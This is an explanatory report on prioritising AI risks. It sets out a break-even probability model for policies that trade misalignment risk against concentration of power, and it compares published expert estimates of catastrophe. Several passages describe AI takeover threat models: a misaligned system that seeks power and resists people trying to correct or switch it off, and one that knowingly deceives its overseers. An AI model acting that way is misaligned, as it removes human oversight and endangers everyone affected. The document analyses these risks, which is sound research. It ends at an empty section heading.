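# How Contested Probability Estimates Change Which AI Risk Comes First

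## Three AI risks and how a break-even probability works

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe in several ways. A system might pursue aims that its makers never intended, a terrorist might use one to build a biological weapon, or a ruler might use one to take power and keep it. Researchers, companies and governments have limited money, staff and political attention to devote to these dangers, and they disagree about which should come first. Much of the disagreement is expressed in probabilities. People in the field often give a single number, known informally as p(doom), for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. Their published estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

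A gap of that size affects what people should do only under certain conditions. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2% and another puts it at 20%. If a policy against it is worth adopting whenever the chance is above 1%, both should support the policy despite their disagreement. If the policy is worth adopting only above 10%, only the second person should support it. Each of these thresholds is a break-even probability, the probability of one risk at which two options are equally good while everything else stays fixed.

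### The three risks

Misalignment risk is the chance that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. The worry centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe the mechanism most writers fear. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal and enough ability would have a reason to take control from humans. The extreme case is an AI takeover. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. An AI that gives its overseers convincing answers it knows to be wrong is misaligned, while one that burns out a power line because it had no idea the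 line needed maintenance has made a mistake, which ordinary safety engineering handles fairly well.

Misuse risk is the chance that people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The system does what its user asks, but the user intends harm. Shah and colleagues use this difference to separate misuse from misalignment because the two need different remedies. To guard against misuse, a developer can restrict access, monitor users and protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. To guard against misalignment, it needs better ways to check and shape the system's own behaviour.

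The third risk is concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked control. The extreme case is a human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize control. Writers disagree most about how to classify this risk. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats it as a second kind of misuse, "misuse for seizing power", alongside misuse for destruction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also classify it as misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies it as a systemic risk, one that emerges from the way AI fits into economies and political systems. Shah and colleagues define misuse as use against the developer's wishes, which seems to exclude a company head who orders his own company's systems to seize power.

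How a risk is categorized matters because a probability estimate applies only to the risk as defined. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds where participants see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. Their "power centralization" category includes unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality, so an expert's estimate for it covers more than dictatorship. Two other categories, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", overlap. They note that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two probabilities would count some catastrophes twice.

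### A policy that lowers one risk and raises another

Some safety measures lower one of the three risks while raising another, so the order of the risks matters for more than budgets. A much-debated example is the proposal to merge the competing western AGI projects into one, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines. Rival projects have an incentive to hurry and skimp on safety. A single project would have no western rival to outrun and could spend more time making its systems safe before making them more powerful, which should lower misalignment risk. But the merger would also leave one organisation, closely tied to the US government, with no western competitor of similar ability. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if its leaders built AI systems secretly loyal to those leaders, which would raise the risk of concentration of power.

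Other measures can also reduce one risk while raising another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since nobody can carry out a plan for domination with an AGI that ignores instructions. They add that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this effect. Amodei sees a similar "genuine tension" between preventing misuse and preventing concentration of power, because overreacting to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state.

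### Deriving the break-even

Calculating the trade-off requires a number for each part. Let $p$ be the probability of a misalignment catastrophe and $c$ the probability of lasting concentration of power, both if nobody adopts the policy. The policy's effect sizes are $a$, the fraction by which it cuts $p$, and $b$, the amount it adds to $c$. Each outcome also needs a severity weight, which is the share of the future's value that it destroys: $L_M$ for misalignment and $L_C$ for concentration of power.

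Without the policy, the expected loss is

$$p\,L_M + c\,L_C.$$

With the policy, it is

$$(1-a)\,p\,L_M + (c+b)\,L_C.$$

Subtract the second line from the first and what remains is the policy's net benefit, $a\,p\,L_M - b\,L_C$. The policy is better when $a\,p\,L_M$ exceeds $b\,L_C$, which happens when $p$ is above

$$p^{*} = \frac{b\,L_C}{a\,L_M}.$$

The running example is an invented policy, and all its numbers and the variations on them are illustrations. The policy cuts misalignment risk by a fifth ($a$ = 20%) and adds 3 percentage points of concentration risk ($b$ = 3 points). Concentration of power is assumed to be half as bad as a misalignment catastrophe ($L_C/L_M$ = 0.5). The break-even probability of misalignment is therefore 0.03 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 7.5%. At that probability, the policy removes 1.5 points of misalignment risk, which equals the 3 added points of concentration risk at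 half weight. Someone who puts misalignment at 20% should favour the policy, because it removes 4 points of misalignment risk and adds only 1.5 weighted points of concentration risk. Someone who puts it at 2% should oppose the policy, because it removes only 0.4 points and adds the same 1.5.

The existing level of concentration risk, $c$, drops out because the example fixes the increase in percentage points. If the policy instead made concentration 30% more likely than it already was, $b$ would depend on $c$. A person who started from 2% would then get a break-even probability of 1.5%, and a person who started from 20% would get 15%. So two people can agree about misalignment and about the 30% increase, yet reach different conclusions about the policy because they disagree about how likely concentration was to begin with.

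The formula also adds the two losses as if each could happen regardless of the other. But a dictator cannot seize power in a future that AI systems have already taken over, so the added concentration risk applies only to the remaining futures. Correcting for this changes the running example only slightly. If the starting concentration risk is 5%, the break-even falls from 7.5% to about 7.2%. The correction would be larger for someone who thinks both catastrophes are likely.

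Suppose the invented policy also cuts misuse risk by 1 point, and misuse and concentration are weighted equally. That benefit offsets a third of the harm, so the break-even probability of misalignment falls from 7.5% to 5%. A 3-point cut would offset all of the harm, making the policy worth adopting at any probability of misalignment above zero. Other harms, such as delayed medical progress, raise the break-even.

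### How the break-even moves

The break-even probability is proportional to the added concentration risk $b$ and to the ratio of the weights, and inversely proportional to the cut in misalignment risk $a$. The illustrations below start from the running example.

| Illustration | Cut in misalignment risk | Added concentration risk | Weight of concentration relative to misalignment | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
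| Running example | 20% | 3 points | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Stronger safety effect | 40% | 3 points | 0.5 | 3.75% |
| Weaker safety effect | 10% | 3 points | 0.5 | 15% |
| Good checks on power | 20% | 1 point | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Poor checks on power | 20% | 6 points | 0.5 | 15% |
| Concentration a tenth as bad | 20% | 3 points | 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Both equally bad | 20% | 3 points | 1 | 15% |
| Concentration half as bad again | 20% | 3 points | 1.5 | 22.5% |
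| Weak effect, poor checks, equal weights | 5% | 6 points | 1 | 120% |

The policy in the last row adds more risk than it removes, whatever the probability of a misalignment catastrophe. Even if that catastrophe were certain, cutting its probability by one twentieth would remove 5 percentage points of risk, while the policy would add 6.

### When a spread of estimates matters

Disagreement about a probability matters for a decision only if the break-even lies between the estimates. In the running example, where the break-even is 7.5%, estimates of 10% and 40% lead to the same choice, while estimates of 6% and 9% lead to opposite choices. The size of a disagreement is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the same two estimates can matter for one policy but not for another with a different break-even.

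A wrong decision also does more harm the further the true probability is from the break-even. Wrongly rejecting the hypothetical policy loses a net 0.3% of the value of the future if the true probability is 9%, and 6.5% if it is 40%.

A policy can also move both risks in the same direction, in which case no break-even probability exists. If it reduces both, $b$ is negative in the formula and the net benefit is positive at every value of $p$. If it increases both, the net benefit is always negative. According to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, secret training increases the risks of both loss of control and concentration of power. Anyone who accepts both judgments should oppose it whether they put the probability of misalignment at 1% or 50%. For a policy that reduces both risks, the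 two probabilities still affect how much it is worth, and so whether it justifies large sacrifices, but not whether it helps.

A survey by Saeri and colleagues gives a rough example of the favourable case. It asked experts to imagine "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years fell from 18% to 11% for power centralization, and by 8 points to 9% for AI misalignment. The experts evidently imagined a package that did not trade one of these risks off against the other. But the description was deliberately brief, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different packages.

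### The other contested numbers

Effect sizes are at least as uncertain as $p$. Saeri and colleagues report a drop of nearly half in misalignment risk, more than twice the cut in the running example. But that is the effect of an unspecified bundle of measures, so a government can learn little from it about any single one. They also warn that the larger reductions may be partly due to high starting figures having more room to fall.

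There is even less evidence about specific policies. Forethought expected a single western project to reduce racing between western companies and to concentrate power, but found it "not clear what the effect size here would be". A merger might also provoke China to speed up, which could raise the risk of AI takeover. In that case the policy would increase both takeover risk and the risk from concentrated power. If governments could regulate several competing projects well, a merger would reduce racing less, and $a$ would be smaller.

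Forethought's tentative conclusion that centralising is probably harmful also depends on a probability. Its researchers put their own p(doom) from misalignment at under 10% and said that they had not modelled the trade-off. A model would help because, at the invented break-even of 7.5%, some people with estimates under 10% should reject such a policy and others should accept it.

Severity weights raise a different difficulty because they mix facts with values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and notes that a disempowered humanity might survive and even prosper materially. A misalignment catastrophe could end in any of the three, so $L_M$ is an average over endings. For example, if half of such catastrophes meant extinction, with a weight of 1, and half meant disempowerment,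 with a weight of 0.6, then $L_M$ would be 0.8. With $L_C$ still at 0.5, the break-even in the running example would rise from 7.5% to about 9.4%.

The weight also has to match the event that the probability describes. Saeri and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which is far less severe than the loss of humanity's entire future. Their scale puts authoritarian lock-in at the same level, though they acknowledge that lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a human takeover could be the worse of the two, which would raise the ratio of weights above 1.

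Small uncertainties in the inputs compound. If the cut in misalignment risk, the added concentration risk and the ratio of weights in the running example could each be too high or too low by a factor of two, the break-even could lie between about 0.9% and 60%. Two people who both put misalignment at 10% could then reach opposite conclusions about the policy without either making an arithmetic error.

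## How far apart the published estimates are

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a small fraction of 1% to 70%, a much wider gap than between the invented 2% and 20% in the running example. Some of the gap is real disagreement about AI, but some exists because people answered different questions. One study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, while another counts only extinction or something equally permanent, and the forecasts cover periods ranging from three years to the rest of the century.

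### The panel that rated all three risks

Only one of the large studies, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, put separate numbers on misuse, misalignment and concentration of power. It ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for a "business as usual" future, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future with pragmatic mitigations. They rated only risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, 80 in power centralization and 125 in misalignment.

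Under business as usual, the average chance of a catastrophic outcome was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks (95% confidence interval 15.1 to 27.5), 18.0% for power centralization (12.1 to 24.8) and about 17% for misalignment. The two intervals mostly overlap, and the misalignment figure falls inside both. With pragmatic mitigations, the averages drop to 12%, 11% and 9%, respectively. These numbers are very little help in deciding which of the three risks is biggest. The intervals also understate how much the experts differ, because they measure only the uncertainty in the panel's average. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on the catastrophic level.

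The catastrophic level covers a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or harms without any deaths, such as a total surveillance state. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Even at $100 billion, a single very expensive cyberattack could count as catastrophic. An expert could consistently give a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and a close to zero chance that they end humanity. The 21% therefore needs a severity weight far below the 0.5 or 1 used in the running example.

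The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. They are specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers. Only nine of the experts worked at a company that builds the most advanced AI systems.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers gave their probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave much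 higher numbers than the rest. The running example's break-even of 7.5% lies between the two, so the choice between mean and median could decide the policy.

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences or journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the same question as before, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

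The mean rose by only about 2 points, which suggests a smaller change in opinion than the doubling of the median does. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%, and a slightly different sample could have put it lower. Another 18 months or more passed before publication. AI Impacts drew its sample from conferences and journals where the frontier companies now publish less, so the survey probably underrepresents their researchers.

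Wording affects survey answers, though the averages don't always show it. AI Impacts asked about extinction in three versions, and the mean for all of them together, 18.2%, is almost the same as for the general version alone. The wording may have made no difference, or one version may have drawn higher answers and another lower ones. In questions about timing, the difference was 56 years. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave the same chance to full automation of every occupation only by 2098. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts could not clearly explain the gap. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), counts such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys. It adds that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic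 about the field's potential.

Kestin and Soares put a reworded version of the AI Impacts question to a different audience. In March 2026 they surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. They told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of a free answer. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Most of the difference from the researchers' 5% probably reflects who chose to attend. The 20-point rise in the median also exaggerates the event's effect, because the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

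*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), the newest result in this group, reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The typical answer was about 10%. The paper cautions that these are not independent judgments, since the models probably repeat their training data, which includes published expert polls. The answers should not count as additional evidence.

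### Forecasting panels

Professional and amateur forecasters whose predictions can be scored tend to give lower numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023, forecasters made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite its estimate of roughly a 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century. They also compare their own results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. Saeri and colleagues point to research showing that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of accurate predictions.

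More recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Every few months, the institute puts new questions to LEAP, its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In a slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best people in mental and physical work, the median expert gave 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 estimate rises more than twelvefold.

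These numbers are conditional, so a reader who wants an overall probability has to decide how likely rapid progress is. For example, someone who accepts both medians for 2100 and treats slow progress as the only alternative would get an overall figure of 4% if she thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, and 8% if she thinks it is 75% likely. An earlier result from the panel can't supply this weight, because it is a forecast of how panelists will vote rather than of whether the scenario will happen. After a critic commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the question had not asked for a probability, the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match.

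### Named individuals

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that both companies were gambling with humanity's future. Around the same time, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems aligned with human values, wrote that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade is greater than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives his timeframe correctly in the body, but the summary at the top has "this decade", which would move the deadline from 2036 to about 2030 and make the claim much stronger.

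Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Nanda and Hubinger both gave lower bounds, so either could mean 11% or 60%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said approximately 50% but gave no time horizon, as Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Klainerman also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which would mean about one chance in three each year. This figure is the highest of these and has the weakest sourcing.

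Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the people it interviewed are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. At the time of the report, it had released 12 of its 22 interviews. The figures therefore show that some well-informed people hold very high estimates, but not how common such estimates are inside the companies.

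Others have avoided numbers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take "meaningful" as 2% or as 30%, and those readings lead to opposite decisions in the running example.

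### The estimates side by side

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Horizon and conditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 AI risk experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable intangible harm | To September 2030, business as usual | Means: weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%, power centralization 18.0%, misalignment about 17% |
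| The same experts | The same | To September 2030, pragmatic mitigations | Means: 12%, 11% and 9% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Kestin and Soares) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (Saeri and colleagues) | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
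| AI experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100, slow progress | Medians: 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100, rapid progress | Medians: 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 (Los Angeles Times) | Human extinction from AI | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Neel Nanda, 2026 (The Jerusalem Post) | Human extinction from AI | None | At least 10% |
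| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 (Klainerman) | Human extinction | None | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, 2026 (Klainerman) | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

At face value, the estimates fall on both sides of the running example's 7.5% break-even. Someone who accepted the tournament's 3%, the researchers' 2023 median of 5% or any of the slow-progress forecasts would reject the invented policy. Someone who accepted the researchers' 2024 median of 10%, either of their means or any of the four individual figures would adopt it. But the break-even applies to the probability of a misalignment catastrophe of a particular severity, and hardly any of these figures are estimates of exactly that.

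### Different events and different deadlines

The researchers' median estimate in 2024 and the forecasting panel's estimate for 2100 with rapid progress are both 10%, but the two events only partly overlap. Only the panel's definition covers a pandemic that kills 15% of humanity and then ends, and only the survey's covers a bloodless but permanent loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for harms that reach about 10% of the world's population and leave recovery possible, and "existential" for harms from which humanity cannot recover. It treats a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. It is unclear whether a respondent to the AI Impacts survey should count such a regime as disempowerment of "the human species", since some humans would still be in charge.

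The question about future AI advances also doesn't specify a cause. It covers an AI system that seizes control, a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and perhaps a dictator. Treating the answer as a probability of misalignment therefore overstates misalignment by an unknown amount. Suppose a researcher answers 10% and attributes half of that to misuse. Her probability of a misalignment catastrophe is then 5%, so she should reject the running example's policy, even though using the full 10% would lead her to support it. The 5% she attributes to misuse would affect her decision only if the policy also changed misuse risk.

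A broader event sometimes gets a lower estimate than a narrower one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about any AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one ever happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians, which is only a rough method, gives about 16%. The Delphi experts gave 21% by 2030 to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi scale also counts damage to rights, privacy and democracy, which explains some of the difference. The rest is probably because the Delphi panel was more worried and its estimate is a mean rather than a median.

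How much the deadline matters depends on when someone expects the danger. Someone who thinks the next ten years will settle the matter will give nearly the same probability for 2036 as for 2100, while someone who expects a steady risk will give very different ones. A 10% chance in every decade from now to 2100 adds up to about 54%, though this steady rate is an illustration and not Hubinger's view. The forecasting panel's median expert is between these positions, with half of the risk by 2100 in the rapid scenario arriving by 2050. Comparing a policy's effects on two risks therefore requires probabilities with the same deadline. If one estimate covered five years and the other a century, the second risk would look larger just because it has more time to happen.

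### Missing numbers for misuse and concentration of power

The named individuals all give figures for extinction, and the public debate around them is mostly about humans losing control of AI. Nobody in the table gives a probability for a person or small group seizing lasting power with the help of AI. The Delphi study's 18% comes closest, but it covers a much broader category.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts a narrower political question, about how many more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies only China and Russia that way. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Democratic backsliding can create the conditions for a takeover, but many countries have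 reversed it. The 25% forecast is therefore weak evidence about the chance of permanent rule by a small group, and it does not show how much of the backsliding AI would cause.

The panel's most precise forecast about misuse concerns crime rather than mass death. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. When panelists explained how AI might kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, they most often mentioned critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. They mentioned military systems less often, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often still.

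A newer poll points the other way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Most respondents saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% also found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. These answers show what researchers worry about, but a break-even formula requires a probability for each risk, and the poll gives neither.

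The lack of numbers matters most for policies that raise the probability of concentrated power by a percentage of its existing level, like the variant of the running example that makes it 30% more likely. With the Delphi study's 18% as the starting point, the break-even probability of misalignment would be 13.5%. Someone who thought lasting control by a small group was only a tenth as likely as the study's broad category would get 1.35%. No published survey yet includes the question that would settle which starting point is better.

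## The case for putting misalignment first

People who rank misalignment above other AI risks differ widely about how likely it is. Research leaders at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Nate Soares heads, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond quickly and forcefully. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky make the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lower estimates can lead to similar policies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write for MIRI's governance team that "only" a 10% chance would justify a worldwide halt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who initially estimated about 5%, now also supports the right kind of global ban.

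The case for putting misalignment first concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Proponents argue that the loss from misalignment would be total and permanent, that it would happen whoever built the system, and that halting ASI development would also reduce the other risks.

### A loss nobody can recover from

MIRI argues that an AI system may end up with a goal that only resembles the intended one, because developers adjust billions of numbers in training until its behaviour looks right instead of writing its goals in directly. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who reproduced but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until junk food existed. A system that can finish long, difficult projects must also be good at getting around obstacles, and if its goal is wrong, those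 obstacles include the people trying to correct it or switch it off.

Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and learning from the failures. MIRI argues that this will not work with ASI, because some of the hardest problems appear only once a system is powerful enough to win against humans, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. Scher and colleagues therefore separate misalignment from the other dangers on their list, including engineered pandemics, war and extreme concentration of power. They write that these other dangers could cause unprecedented catastrophes, but that humanity could probably survive them.

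This distinguishes misalignment from most forms of misuse more clearly than from concentration of power. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the current path, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, and that little would prevent permanent authoritarian rule. Humanity would survive such a regime but might never remove it. Anyone who ranks misalignment above concentration of power therefore needs another reason, either that misalignment is more likely or that extinction is much worse than permanent dictatorship.

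### Whoever builds it

The central sentence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes in *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds ASI with anything like current techniques. If they are right, a careful company or a democratic government gains nothing by building ASI before a reckless one does, because none of them could control it.

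The same reasoning applies to a would-be dictator. MIRI says developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with an ASI, so a ruler who told one to seize power for him would lose control along with everyone else. That would make human takeover using superintelligence a minor worry. But the argument does not apply to weaker systems. An AI well short of superintelligence might help a terrorist with a pathogen, and a government could use one for mass surveillance.

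### What a halt would do to the other risks

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban the largest AI training runs, track the specialised chips they need and restrict some research. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that they know how to align ASI. They argue that the halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states, so people who do not worry about misalignment could support it too.

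*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, partly supports this. It rates four possible futures on four risks.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
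| Rival states threaten sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Bad lock-in" means a harmful state of affairs that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship. A halt gets the same rating for this risk as today's light regulation. Six months later Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, wrote that their agreement creates some pathways to authoritarianism but carries less of that risk than the current trajectory. The two assessments are compatible, because a three-level scale can miss a modest difference. The ratings also come from people who already favour a halt, so they show what advocates claim but are weak evidence of what would happen.

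The lock-in rating determines whether there is a break-even probability of misalignment, above which a halt reduces total risk. If a halt leaves concentration of power unchanged, it reduces total risk however unlikely misalignment is, before counting any harm from slower progress. If the halt's monitoring regime adds to concentration of power, the halt reduces total risk only if misalignment is likely enough to outweigh that increase.

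### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to calculate that estimate is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first published in April 2021, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking or military strategy. He split the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

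| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against their makers' wishes but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
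| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, for example if someone builds such a system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

He differs most from MIRI in his reasons for the fourth and fifth steps. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. A system seeking power would need computers, money and perhaps factories, and it would face human defenders with AI tools. He expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt new laws, product recalls or even bans. But he doubts that warnings will be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the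 1980s, yet climate change is still getting worse.

Small disagreements about each step's probability become large disagreements about the total because the probabilities are multiplied. For example, adding 10 percentage points to each step, with the last capped at 100%, gives a total of 12.7%, while subtracting 10 points from each gives 1.6%. Two people who differ by at most 20 points on any step would then differ eightfold on the total, and the running example's 7.5% break-even would fall between their estimates. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

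The total can also rise without any change in views about alignment. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts with median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research. Someone who accepts these forecasts should treat the first step as nearly certain by 2070, which alone raises the total to 7.9%. If they also treat the second step as certain, because companies are already competing to build systems that plan and act, the total rises to 9.9%.

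People also dispute whether the problem should be divided into six steps. They hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so a longer chain tends to produce a lower overall probability. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that the question should be how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how a catastrophe could happen. He notes that Soares has a similar complaint. Under Lifland's framing, multiplying the probabilities lowers the chance of safety instead of the chance of catastrophe. If safety requires three things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of success is only 51% and the risk is 49%.

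Carlsmith had seen part of this problem. He redid the calculation with three steps, and again with each step phrased as a good outcome, and got about 5% risk each time. He admits this is a weak check, since by then he was used to thinking in the original six steps.

Carlsmith has since raised his estimate. A note he added in May 2022 puts the total above 10% by 2070, without new figures for the individual steps. *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, his essay from late 2025, gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. That figure has no deadline and does not exclude catastrophes caused by people, so it is not a direct update of the two earlier estimates. He adds that he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic, and that he expects to emphasise it more relative to threats such as AI-powered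 authoritarianism.

### What misbehaviour in tests does to the estimate

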